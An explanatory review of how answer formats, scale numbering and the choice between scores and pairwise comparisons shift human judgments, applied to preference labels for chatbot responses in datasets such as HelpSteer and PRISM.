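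Easy comparison can also mislead people when two scores are nearly equal, because seeing which number is larger doesn't tell them whether the difference matters. Milkman, one of the team, told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's magazine, that people shouldn't pick a banana bread recipe rated 4.8 over one rated 4.7 without considering the ingredients. A word count or an automatic fact-checking score beside a chatbot response could mislead raters in the same way, since the response's other features would have no numbers. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments dealt with managerial, policy and consumer choices, and participants compared short lists of attributes, not passages of text.

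### Features in the same units as the answer

Scale compatibility is the idea that a feature counts for more when it shares its units with the answer. People naming a price in dollars, for example, tend to give extra weight to features expressed in dollars. The classic evidence is the preference reversal, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

Before they took such bets to the Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tried them on students. One pair looked like this:

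- a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
- a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average, but the first is much safer and the second offers a smaller chance of a bigger prize. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. No money changed hands. The table shows the results for six pairs.

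| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students split about evenly when choosing between the bets, but priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 asked a higher price for the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. They had also rated how strong each preference was, and the ratings were just as high for the choices they later contradicted, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

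Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the result to a starting point that people have when pricing a bet but not when choosing between two. Someone pricing the long shot starts with the $16 prize, because it is already an amount of money, then marks it down for the poor odds. Chances are hard to convert into dollars, so people don't mark the price down far enough. The safer bet needs hardly any markdown from its $4 prize. Consistent with this explanation, students asked an average of $3.56 more than the long shots were worth and seven cents less than the safer bets were worth.

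Could careless answers produce the same table? Suppose that a share *p* of true preferences favour the safer bet, and that people make mistakes at some fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Label the cells of the table *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row. The mistakes then cancel out of the following expression:

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d) - (b+c)}$$

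The table gives about 0.29, but *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half, so no error rates fit the data exactly. Even at one half, mistakes would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, whereas in the table one kind is nearly 14 times as common as the other.

A second experiment used 49 pairs of bets and asked for the highest price a person would pay instead of the lowest price at which they would sell. People name lower prices as buyers than as sellers, and the expected reversals fell from 42.5% of answers to 27.1%, so the wording of the price question also matters. The larger set of bets let Lichtenstein and Slovic see which features affected prices and which affected choices. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safer bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prizes did not affect choices. The difference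 in possible losses had a correlation of 0.82 with choosing the safer bet but did not affect prices.

That last finding does not fit scale compatibility well. Losses are also in dollars, so they should have counted for more when people named a price. Shared units may explain only part of the effect, and the rest may come from people starting with the most obvious amount and adjusting too little.

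The paper also cites an earlier finding by Lichtenstein and Slovic that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices between bets, depend mainly on the probabilities, whereas prices depend mainly on the money. Ratings and prices are both numbers, so the units of the answer seem to matter more than the fact that it is a number. A seven-point score for a chatbot response has no natural counterpart in the text, so scale compatibility should have little effect on it. The effect might be larger if raters saw an accuracy score out of seven and then gave an overall score on the same scale.

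Real stakes and careful instruction did not remove the reversals. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money, answered each question three times and heard their earlier answers before giving the final one. Six reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then interviewed 11 of the students and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six changed an answer with little persuasion, and two refused to change any. The other three changed only after the experimenter showed how to take their points by selling them the long shot at their own high price, swapping it for the safer bet they preferred, and buying the safer bet back at their lower price.

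One student said the value of the long shot had "changed because it wasn't being compared with something". His explanation points to a weakness in the whole design, which is that participants chose between bets in pairs but priced them one at a time. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of the effect came from pricing instead of choosing and how much came from seeing one bet instead of two.

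### The most important feature

When people choose between options, they also seem to favour the feature they consider most important. Tversky and colleagues established this prominence effect in 1988 by comparing choice with matching. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes matching as a task in which the researcher leaves one number blank and asks what value would make the two options equally good.

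Suppose a rater sees every score for responses P and Q except P's score for detail, and fills in the score that would make the two equally good. A rater who weights accuracy and detail equally will write 5, since P's accuracy score of 8 and a 5 for detail average 6.5, the same as Q. P's actual score for detail is 4, which is lower than 5, so the researcher concludes that this rater prefers Q. If the rater nevertheless picks P when asked to choose between the two, accuracy must have counted for more in the choice. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on detail, P would need only a 1 for detail to equal Q, so its actual 4 would make it the preferred response.

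Scale compatibility could produce the same discrepancy, because the rater answers with a detail score and that alone may give detail more weight. Hiding P's accuracy instead would separate the two explanations, because the rater would then answer with an accuracy score. Scale compatibility should then raise the weight on accuracy, whereas the prominence effect would still give accuracy less weight than it has in a choice.

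Raters labelling chatbot responses aren't asked to do matching, so results for ordinary ratings are more useful here. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* compared several response formats, using options described by two attributes, such as price and quality. People most favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one. They favoured it least in matching and when they gave each option a monetary value, with rating scales in between.

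"Slightly better" and "much better" record how strongly someone prefers one response to another. On this evidence, they should behave like a plain choice, even if the software stores them as numbers. Scoring each response should put somewhat less weight on the most important feature than choosing does. If that feature is accuracy, a team that moves from scores to comparisons might see P gain on Q. The difference between scores and comparisons should be smaller than the difference between choice and matching, which most of the early evidence covers.

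There are two main explanations for the effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* favours the view that different questions prompt different kinds of reasoning. "Which is better?" encourages people to use a simple rule, such as picking the option that wins on the most important feature, while "how much?" encourages them to trade features off against each other. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes the effect to the purpose of the task. The most important feature gains weight when people are trying to tell options apart and loses weight when they are trying to make them equal. If the second explanation is right, even a numeric score could favour the most important feature if raters use it to tell responses apart.

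A study of shopping complicates the prediction for chatbot responses. Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, distinguish features that are easy to compare precisely, such as price, from features that are harder to compare but mean more on their own, such as a brand name. Price tended to count for more when people chose between products, and brand when they rated how likely they would be to buy each one. A shopper might rate a well-known television higher but still choose a cheaper, obscure one when the two are side by side.

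For many shoppers, price is also the most important feature, so both accounts predict that choosing will increase its weight. The predictions differ when the most important feature is hard to compare. Raters may care most about accuracy, but checking two long answers for errors is harder than seeing which is shorter or has more examples. The prominence effect predicts that a comparison will increase the weight on accuracy, while Nowlis and Simonson's account predicts that it will increase the weight on length or the number of examples. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how easily raters can check the facts.

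### Features that are hard to judge alone

Nowlis and Simonson's ratings and choices differed both in the kind of answer people gave and in whether they compared the products directly. Hsee's 1996 evaluability hypothesis concerns only the effect of direct comparison. A feature is evaluable if a person can tell whether a given value of it is good or bad. Features that are hard to evaluate carry little weight when someone sees one option alone, and more weight when they can compare it with another.

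The imaginary programmers from the opening section are the standard example. People offered more to the experienced candidate when they saw both, and more to the one with better grades when they saw only one. The reversal came from whether they saw the candidates together or separately. Neither numbers as such nor the answer format can explain it, because experience and grades both appeared as numbers and everyone answered with a salary.

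The experiment is also a warning against assuming that numbers always give a feature more weight, since "70 programs" is a precise number and still counted for little on its own. Chang and colleagues' summary of this research names three things that make a feature evaluable:

- seeing the options together
- knowing the range of values the feature can take
- having a built-in sense of the scale, as people do with temperature

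A company could therefore help someone who sees a single candidate by adding that most applicants have written about 20 programs. Some features of chatbot responses are also hard to judge alone. A rater who reads one answer with four cited sources may not know whether four is a lot, but will notice the sources at once if the next answer has none.

Evaluability does not explain quantification fixation. People choosing between two engineers saw both, and those who read phrases knew exactly what the phrases meant, but switching which feature had the numbers still changed their choices. Chang and colleagues therefore propose adding comparison fluency to the list, because people may be able to evaluate a feature and still find it harder to use than another.

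The hypothesis also does not establish which judgment to trust. Seeing two answers together can expose a real flaw, such as a missing warning, that a rater would overlook in one answer alone. It can also draw attention to a difference that would never bother someone who reads only one answer, as chatbot users usually do.

### When format matters only at some costs

Format doesn't have to shift every decision in the same way. Müller (2024), in *Adapt/Exchange Decisions Depend on Structural and Surface Features*, had people run a simulated chemical plant with a reactor too small for its production target. They could adapt the settings, by raising the temperature and changing the mixing speed, or exchange the reactor for a bigger one. Adapting always meant larger and riskier changes to the process, while exchanging meant the physical work of restacking five large plastic blocks, which took about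 seven seconds.

Müller measured the changes to the process in steps and showed them as distances on a pair of graphs, as a separate number for each setting, or as one total for each option. Adapting took 3, 6 or 18 steps, and exchanging took a sixth, a third or half as many. People who considered the steps for both options would exchange more often when exchanging took a sixth as many steps as adapting than when it took half as many, while people who only asked whether adapting was good enough would ignore the difference.

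In the first experiment, format affected how people compared adapting with exchanging only when adapting took 6 steps, the middle level. At that level, people paid attention to the cost of exchanging with numbers but not with graphs. When adapting took 3 steps, they mostly adapted, regardless of the format or the cost of exchanging. When it took 18, they paid attention to the cost of exchanging in all three formats. People could therefore compare the two costs using graphs, but the graphs seem to have discouraged them from making the effort when the answer was unclear and adapting looked tolerable.

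This pattern needs a larger test because each of the two experiments had only 25 participants. The interaction between format and both costs was only just significant in the first experiment and not significant in the second, although in the second experiment people at the middle cost again took the cost of exchanging into account with numbers but not with graphs. A simpler result was more consistent across the experiments. Averaged over all costs, lowering the cost of exchanging from half the cost of adapting to a sixth raised the share of exchanges by about 10 percentage points with graphs in both experiments, by 18 points with separate numbers in both, and by 28 and then 22 points with totals.

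The graphs also contained more information, including the limits within which the plant had to operate, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of replacing digits with a picture. The size of the numbers may also have affected the results. In the first experiment, people exchanged the reactor in 31% of trials with graphs and in about 46% with numbers, but the numbers went up to 18 while the axes of the graphs ran from 0 to 1. Müller divided all the numbers by 20 for the second experiment, so that 18 steps became 0.9, and the overall difference between formats was no longer significant. Exchanges became less common with numbers, but they also became more common with graphs, which hadn't changed, so the smaller numbers can't fully explain why the difference shrank.

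Each participant saw the same costs in all three formats, in random order. Several told the experimenter afterwards that they had noticed themselves deciding differently even though they knew the situation was the same.

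## Numbers and words on the answer scale

Survey researchers have tested changes to answer scales for decades, such as asking for "6 out of 7" instead of "very good", mostly with questions about people's lives and opinions. They found that people use the numbers on a scale to work out what its words mean, and that a different set of numbers can produce different answers. The experiments below didn't involve chatbot responses, but they varied the answer format while keeping the question the same, which few of the studies in the last two sections did.

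### One question, two sets of numbers

In July 1988, interviewers from the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life. They answered by choosing a rung on a picture of a ladder, from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top. Some people, chosen at random, saw rungs numbered from 0 to 10, and the rest saw rungs numbered from −5 to 5.

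Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) reported in *Rating Scales* that 34% of people chose one of the bottom six rungs when the ladder was numbered 0 to 10, but only 13% did when it was numbered −5 to 5. With both ladders scored from 0 to 10, the average rating was 6.4 for the first and 7.3 for the second.

They favour the explanation that the numbers changed the meaning of the bottom rung. On this account, people read 0 as having had no particular success and −5 as having failed. Someone whose life has gone all right, with no triumphs or disasters, might choose 4 on the first ladder but would be unlikely to choose −1 on the second.

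People might also have been embarrassed to give themselves a negative number in front of an interviewer. Schwarz and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 101 students filled in a questionnaire anonymously and half of them rated their parents instead of themselves. The average for the students' own success rose from 5.96 with the 0 to 10 scale to 7.38 with the −5 to 5 scale, and the average for their parents' success rose from 7.04 to 8.13. Embarrassment should have affected the ratings of parents less, but the two increases did not differ significantly.

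In a third experiment, 22 students read the answer of a man who had supposedly rated his satisfaction with his health one step above the bottom of the scale. Students who saw that answer as −4 guessed that he had visited a doctor 2.2 times in the past month, and those who saw it as 1 guessed 1.0 times. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the numbers also affect people who read the answers later.

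The numbers on a scale don't always affect answers this much. *The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales* describes a 1993 experiment by O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues that varied the numbers and the words separately. The top of the scale was always "given much more power", and the bottom was either "given much less power" or "not given any more power". The "much less" wording led more people to choose the midpoint and fewer to choose the bottom, whichever numbers they saw. The answers were otherwise nearly identical.

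The effect can even go the other way. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) analysed a survey of about 3,300 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain, who rated the impact of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". When asked about its impact on people in the world, 82% of those given a −5 to 5 scale chose a point below the middle, compared with 71% of those given a 0 to 10 scale. Across five such questions, the average was about 0.6 points lower with the negative numbers. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that people who considered climate change serious used the minus signs to show it, but they had no questions on other topics to test this idea with.

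The survey also shows why a reliability check can miss a format effect. People's answers to the five questions agreed with each other about equally well on both scales. This kind of agreement doesn't change when a format moves all of someone's answers in the same direction.

Something similar could happen with chatbot responses. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rater might give "About ten minutes" a 2 for helpfulness, to mean it helps a little. On a scale from −3 to 3, the same point is −2, which seems to mean the answer does harm, so the rater might choose a higher score. A rater judging an offensive response might do the opposite and welcome the chance to score it below zero. A team that merges the two sets of scores by adding four to the second would then mix two different judgments.

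### Words at every point

Many scales have words only at the ends. If 1 means "not helpful" and 5 means "perfectly helpful", each rater has to decide what a 3 means, and may decide differently at another time. Schwarz and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Krosnick and Berent which found that scales with words at every point were more reliable than scales with words only at the ends. Other survey researchers have reported the same, and the usual explanation is that without the words, raters have to guess what the points mean. Bottoni and Aizpurua also cite evidence that removing the words can make a scale harder to use, and that people rely on words before numbers when they interpret a scale. The 1993 experiment is consistent with people relying on the words first.

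The wording of the labels at the ends of a scale affects how often people choose them. Pollack, Friedman and Presby found in 1990 that a scale from "terrible" to "superior" gave different results from one that ran from "very bad" to "very good", apparently because people avoid extreme descriptions. If raters hesitate to call any response perfect, a very good response and an outstanding one may both get the second-highest score. The study concerned the strength of the end labels, so it doesn't show whether labeling the points in between would change how many people choose the ends.

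### What a 7 means

Raters who agree about a set of responses can still score them differently. In this invented example, Ana and Ben score the same four responses out of ten.

| Response | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| K | 6 | 3 |
| L | 7 | 5 |
| M | 8 | 7 |
| N | 9 | 9 |

Ana and Ben rank the responses identically, but Ana's 7 means the same as Ben's 5. When each response has only one rater, the scores can misrepresent the ranking they share. If Ana scores L and Ben scores M, both responses get a 7, although both raters think M is better. If Ana scores K and Ben scores L, K gets a 6 and L gets a 5, although both raters prefer L.

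Real raters also differ in how many points of a scale they use. In *Beautiful secrets* (2022), 44 people rated images on a ten-point scale. Thirty-one used all ten points, eight used nine, and five used between six and eight.

One remedy is to subtract each rater's average from their scores, as the researchers did in *IKIWISI* (2025), a study of a tool for checking AI models that interpret images. Ana's average is 7.5 and Ben's is 6, so response L becomes −0.5 for Ana and −1 for Ben. The two still disagree, because Ben's scores are twice as spread out. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation, a measure of spread, fixes this as well:

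$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{rater's average}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

Response L now gets −0.45 from both Ana and Ben. The correction works here because they judged the same four responses. If Ben had scored a worse batch than Ana, his low average would have reflected the worse responses as well as his scoring habits, and subtracting it would have hidden the difference in quality between the batches.

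People also favour certain numbers, a tendency called heaping. On the 0 to 10 ladder in the German survey, 20% of people chose 5, while 7% chose 4 and 14% chose 6. On the other ladder, only 9% chose the middle rung, 0, the same share as the rung above. People seem to be drawn to the number 5 itself, not just to the middle position. Bottoni and Aizpurua also found that people chose the middle more often when it was 5 than when it was 0, even though other answers moved in the opposite direction from those in the German survey. They suggest that a 5 looks like a moderate view and a 0 looks like not taking a side.

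A scale with few points also produces ties. If a rater uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, each equally often, two unrelated responses will tie a third of the time. If the rater used all ten points of a ten-point scale equally often, the responses would tie a tenth of the time. But more points don't necessarily mean more information. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recorded ratings of chatbot responses from 1 to 100, but when they ranked the chatbots they set a tie threshold of five points, so a 71 and a 73 counted as equal. Schwarz and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that seven points generally work best, judged by reliability and by how well people can tell the points apart.

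Finally, equal steps between scores may not reflect equal differences in value. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes its raters' guidelines for a five-point correctness score. A 5 means nothing is missing or false. A 4 allows a small omission but nothing misleading, and a 3 allows a mixture of correct and incorrect information. For someone asking how long to cook chicken, the drop from 4 to 3 could be much worse than the drop from 5 to 4. A reward model trained by regression on these scores would treat the two drops as equal.

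### Scales in preference datasets

According to Lambert, the largest recent releases of human preference data come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. For each pair, at least three raters each chose one of the six grades from HelpSteer2-Preference, coded from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3, or said that neither response was valid. Raters couldn't declare a tie in either dataset.

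Wang and colleagues credit the idea of forcing a choice to early work at Anthropic and to Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. The Llama 2 team also introduced a training method that accounts for the strength of each preference.

The numbers from −3 to 3 follow Schwarz and colleagues' advice to use negative numbers when a scale runs between two opposites and to start from zero when it measures the amount of one thing. In HelpSteer, though, a negative number means only that raters preferred the first response, not that either response was bad. If raters avoided minus signs, the second response would win too often. It did win more often in HelpSteer2-Preference, by 41.6% to 36.5%. But the second response also had the higher helpfulness score more often, by 39.3% to 33.9%, and those scores involved no negative numbers, so the minus signs are unlikely to be the main cause. The second responses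 may have been better, or raters may have favoured whatever they read last.

When the HelpSteer3 team trained a language model to grade responses, it used different numbers and words from those in its guidelines for people. The model's instructions number the six grades from 1 to 6, so "Response 1 is slightly better" and "Response 2 is slightly better" are one point apart instead of two. A helpfulness score of 2 means "slightly helpful" in the guidelines for people and "borderline unhelpful" in the model's instructions. People might well treat those phrases differently, since the first suggests a little helpfulness and the second suggests unhelpfulness.

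PRISM contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They chatted with up to four language models at once and rated each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, because Kirk and colleagues worried that a visible number would act as an anchor and make the scores in one conversation depend on those in another. Hiding the score should also reduce heaping, since raters who can't see it have no reason to prefer 50 to 49, though they can still easily find the ends and the middle of the slider.

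Hiding the number from raters doesn't stop them from using different ranges of the scale. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted people's own views on subjects such as religion and abortion. Each person therefore had to decide what "Perfect" meant. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings and take more mental effort to give. They chose scores partly because researchers can turn scores into rankings later but can't turn rankings into scores.

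### How much better is "slightly better"?

Raters can disagree about the meaning of words as well as numbers, so verbal grades may not avoid the problem of Ana's 7 and Ben's 5. The HelpSteer guidelines define each grade to prevent this, but the definitions changed from one dataset to the next. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters were to use "slightly better" only if the responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. In HelpSteer3-Preference, they could use it for any minor difference worth at most one point of helpfulness. If one response contained a small factual slip, the older rule required at least "better", whereas the newer one could allow "slightly better". Anyone who combined the two datasets would therefore be mixing two meanings of "slightly better".

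The newer definitions also overlap. A difference of one point in helpfulness can be "slightly better" or "better", and a difference of two can be "better" or "much better". Because the definitions depend on scores, differences in the range of scores annotators use can again affect the labels. Ana puts L and M one point apart, and Ben puts them two points apart. Under a rule like this, Ana could call M "slightly better" and Ben could call it "much better", although they agree about both responses.

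A rating of "slightly better" can also mean that the rater saw a tie. Under both sets of guidelines, raters who think two responses are equally good should slightly prefer the shorter one. In the egg example, a rater who thought the answers were equally good would have to enter "B is slightly better", because "About ten minutes" is shorter. In the dataset, this rating would look the same as one from a rater who really preferred B. The extra votes for brevity would be an artefact of the format, since a rater with a tie button would not have cast them.

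Different groups of raters may use the grades differently even under the same rules. Two companies supplied the raters for HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI's ratings of general, science and coding responses were most often near "better", while Translated's ratings of responses in languages other than English were closer to the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from the older ShareGPT collection, were easier and produced more similar responses.

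Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, and those grades cluster around the middle. The coding prompts came from ShareGPT too, but their grades cluster around "better". The companies, languages, prompts and guidelines all varied, so we can't tell from these datasets how much of the difference comes from how people read the words.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between individual raters was only moderate before Wang and colleagues cleaned the data, at 0.489 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.878 after they kept the three most similar grades for each pair, then dropped pairs on which those three still differed widely or averaged out to about zero. The 0.878 therefore covers only judgments selected for agreement. Some of the disagreement behind the 0.489 comes from real differences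 of opinion about the responses, not only from confusion about the words on the scale.

The grades carry some information about how strong a preference is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests this on HelpSteer3 by setting aside one rater's judgment of a pair and checking whether that rater is more likely to pick the same winner when the other raters' grades are stronger. The results support using the grades as a sign of strength, but they don't show that the steps between grades are equal. A grade of "much better" could mean that the gap in quality is large, or just that it is easy to see.

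No published experiment seems to test any of these scales against an alternative wording. HelpSteer2-Preference allows a comparison between scores and verbal grades, but not between "slightly better" and, say, "a little better", or between grades with and without numbers beside them. Kirk and colleagues' reason for hiding PRISM's numbers is plausible, but testing it would require a second group of raters who could see the numbers.

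## Scores and comparisons of the same AI responses

Most of the experiments so far used bets, products, job candidates or survey questions. A few teams have collected both scores and comparisons of the same language model responses, which tests more directly whether the two formats produce the same preference labels. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early example, reported that scores and comparisons disagreed about 60% of the time. Outright reversals were much rarer, and some of the disagreement would probably have arisen without any change of format.

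### The 60% figure

Bansal and colleagues took 500 pairs of responses by Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, and recruited 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. Thirteen workers scored the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. The other thirteen saw the responses in pairs and either picked the better one or called them equal. Both groups had the same guidelines, which mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined three of their answers.

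For comparisons, the combined answer was the majority vote. For scores, it seems to have been the average rounded to the nearest whole number, the rule the team describes for a related analysis. The team then turned each pair of scores into a comparison, in which the response with the higher score won and equal scores counted as a tie. The table shows the share of the 500 pairs with each combination of answers.

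| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores: response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats agree in the three cells on the diagonal, which add up to 40.6%. The remaining 59.4% is the headline figure.

Different people gave the scores and the comparisons, so disagreement between the two doesn't show that people contradict themselves. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* attributes both sets of labels to the same annotators, but the appendix by Bansal and colleagues describes two groups of 13.

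### What ties contribute

The team also collected both kinds of label from GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, and trained its reward models on those labels instead of the human ones. The mix of disagreement types was similar for people and the model.

| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (about 42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Only the scores tied | 27.5% | 29.7% |
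| Only the comparisons tied | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite responses chosen | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Agreement where both formats chose a winner | 66% | 62% |

Human annotators' scores and comparisons favored opposite responses in about one in seven pairs. In another 45% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie.

Rounding creates some of those ties. Suppose three workers give one response 6, 6 and 5, and another response 6, 6 and 7. The averages are 5.67 and 6.33, but both round to 6, so the pair becomes a tie. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale, with about 80% of the responses above 4 and many at a perfect 7, which left little room to separate good responses from very good ones.

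The comparison screen discouraged ties by labeling its tie button "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". The scoring screen had no warning against giving two responses the same number, and one would have made little sense because workers scored each response alone. It is therefore unsurprising that scores tied more often (40.8% of pairs) than comparisons did (30.9%).

Ties in the model's comparisons differ from a person's because GPT-3.5-Turbo had to choose one response and could not call the two equal. The team asked about each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and recorded a tie whenever the choice changed. The order changed the model's choice in 47% of pairs, though Bansal and colleagues describe these ties as hedging. A pair therefore gets the same label whether a person presses "equal" or a model picks whichever response comes first. GPT-4, a stronger model, still gave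 scores and comparisons that disagreed in 50% of pairs. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

Setting ties aside doesn't make the agreement good. If the scores and comparisons were unrelated but kept the same totals, they would still match in about 33% of pairs. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, rescales the result so that 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. For the human table it is:

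$$\kappa = \frac{0.406 - 0.331}{1 - 0.331} \approx 0.11$$

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same calculation gives about 0.06. The formats therefore contradicted each other less often than the headline suggests, but labels from one format still poorly predicted labels from the other.

### How much two groups would disagree anyway

Two groups of people using the same format would also disagree. Bansal and colleagues measured this for comparisons by checking a fourth worker's answer against the majority of the other three. They counted half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, the scores and comparisons in the table agree at almost the same rate, 63.1%, which is the 40.6% of cases where the answers match plus half of the 45% where only one side is a tie.

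Changing the format may reduce agreement more than changing the people does, even though the two figures are nearly equal. The 62.7% compares one person with a group, while the 63.1% compares one group with another. A group's answer is less erratic than one person's, so the second figure should be higher than the first if format had no effect. Half points also inflate both figures, since unrelated scores and comparisons with the totals in the table would still produce about 56%. A fairer test would have had a second group of three people compare the same pairs.

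Ordinary error could produce the 66% agreement that Bansal and colleagues observed where both formats produced a winner, even without any format effect. Suppose each format identifies the better response 78% of the time, and mistakes in one are unrelated to mistakes in the other. Both formats will be right in 61% of pairs and both wrong in 5%, so they will agree in 66%.

Error on that scale is plausible. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had about nine people score each of 200 responses from the PRISM dataset, and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses. For a single person reading text, the share was 0.24. The rest came from people's scoring habits, their differing tastes and chance. Averaging the scores of *k* people raises this reliability from *R*₁ to:

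$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

It is 0.74 with nine people but only 0.49 with three. If the Mechanical Turk workers were about as consistent, two groups of three would have scored the same responses noticeably differently even in the same format.

The pairs on which the formats disagreed also tended to be close. Scores were 1.58 points apart on average when scores and comparisons chose the same winner, and 1.28 points apart when they chose opposite winners. One worker's score for a response differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points. The comparison group's votes were also more evenly split on the inconsistent pairs. These results are consistent with either random error or a real but modest format effect, since both would flip close pairs most easily.

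Bansal and colleagues checked whether the result depended on which three of the four workers they used, and it varied by only 1.6 percentage points. This offers limited reassurance, because any two groups of three drawn from the same four people share at least two members.

### The same people in both formats

In a workshop paper, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) removed one source of uncertainty by giving the same people both tasks. Thirty-three computer science students judged 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, half from its section on helpfulness and half from its section on harmlessness.

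Each student scored responses one at a time from 1 to 5. At a different time and in a different order, the same student compared the same responses in pairs, choosing one or neither and, if they chose one, saying whether it was a little or much better. Two students judged each item in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev gave the students an hour of training but left "quality" undefined so that they would apply their own standards.

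This design allows a comparison that Bansal and colleagues could not make, between changing the person and changing the format.

| | Same answer | Opposite responses chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both scoring | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two people, both comparing | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One person, scoring and comparing | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

A student's scores predicted that student's own comparisons better than another student's comparisons did, so in this study the labeller mattered at least as much as the format. Bansal and colleagues changed both the labellers and the format, so their 60% figure may partly reflect differences between labellers.

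Kappa in this table penalizes opposite choices more heavily than a choice against a tie. Recalculated this way, kappa for the human table from Bansal and colleagues is between 0.16 and 0.21, depending on the exact weights, which is still far below 0.50. Using the same people probably explains part of the difference, but the students also had more training, a shorter scale and different responses to judge.

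Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. Their results allow for that but don't establish it, because no student did the same task twice, so we can't know how much of the 12% rate of outright reversals would have occurred without a change of format. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts who judged the same pair of paintings twice gave the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time, depending on the expert. If the students were that consistent, a 60% match between formats would point to a real effect of format. But they may well have been less consistent, since they weren't specialists and did the two tasks on separate occasions, whereas the experts saw their repeats within one phase of the work.

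The students also disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart, and only about a quarter of the ambiguous items were ambiguous in both formats. They infer that difficulty depends more on the task than on the responses. However, with only two raters per item, a large disagreement is partly luck. An item that most people find hard could easily get two similar answers in one format and two different ones in the other. More raters per item would give a better measure of which responses are hard to judge.

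### What scorers and comparers noticed

Scores and comparisons can disagree because of noise, and perhaps also because scorers and comparers care about different qualities. The abstract of *Peering Through Preferences* gives an example in which people score denser responses higher but favour accuracy when they compare. The paper's worked case shows the opposite pattern.

In that case, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, using the word "peeling" and naming each of two people only once. Neither response met all of these requirements. The first was a short question about who was better at peeling oranges. The second was longer, a story in which one person peels an orange, the other asks for a sip of juice, and the answer appears at the end. Two of the three comparers preferred the story, and one found the short question "kind of boring". The scorers gave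 the short question 4, 4 and 5 and the story 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the story broke so many of the rules.

The same pattern appeared when the task was to explain what the video game series Age of Empires is, using an encyclopedia-style passage. One response summarized the passage, and the other copied it almost word for word and broke off mid-sentence. All three comparers chose the copy for its extra detail. The scorers gave the copy 2, 6 and 4 and the summary 4, 6 and 5, and two of them objected that the copy didn't summarize the passage or merely repeated it.

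Denser responses therefore did better in the comparisons and worse in the scores, perhaps because extra detail stands out when two responses are side by side. But these are only two cases with three people on each side, and the votes in the first were split. Across the larger set of human labels, Bansal and colleagues found no sign of a general preference for longer responses in either format. Winning and losing responses in the comparisons both averaged 49.5 words, and average length stayed between 45 and 50 words at every score from 2 to 7. The number of different words in a response made no visible difference either.

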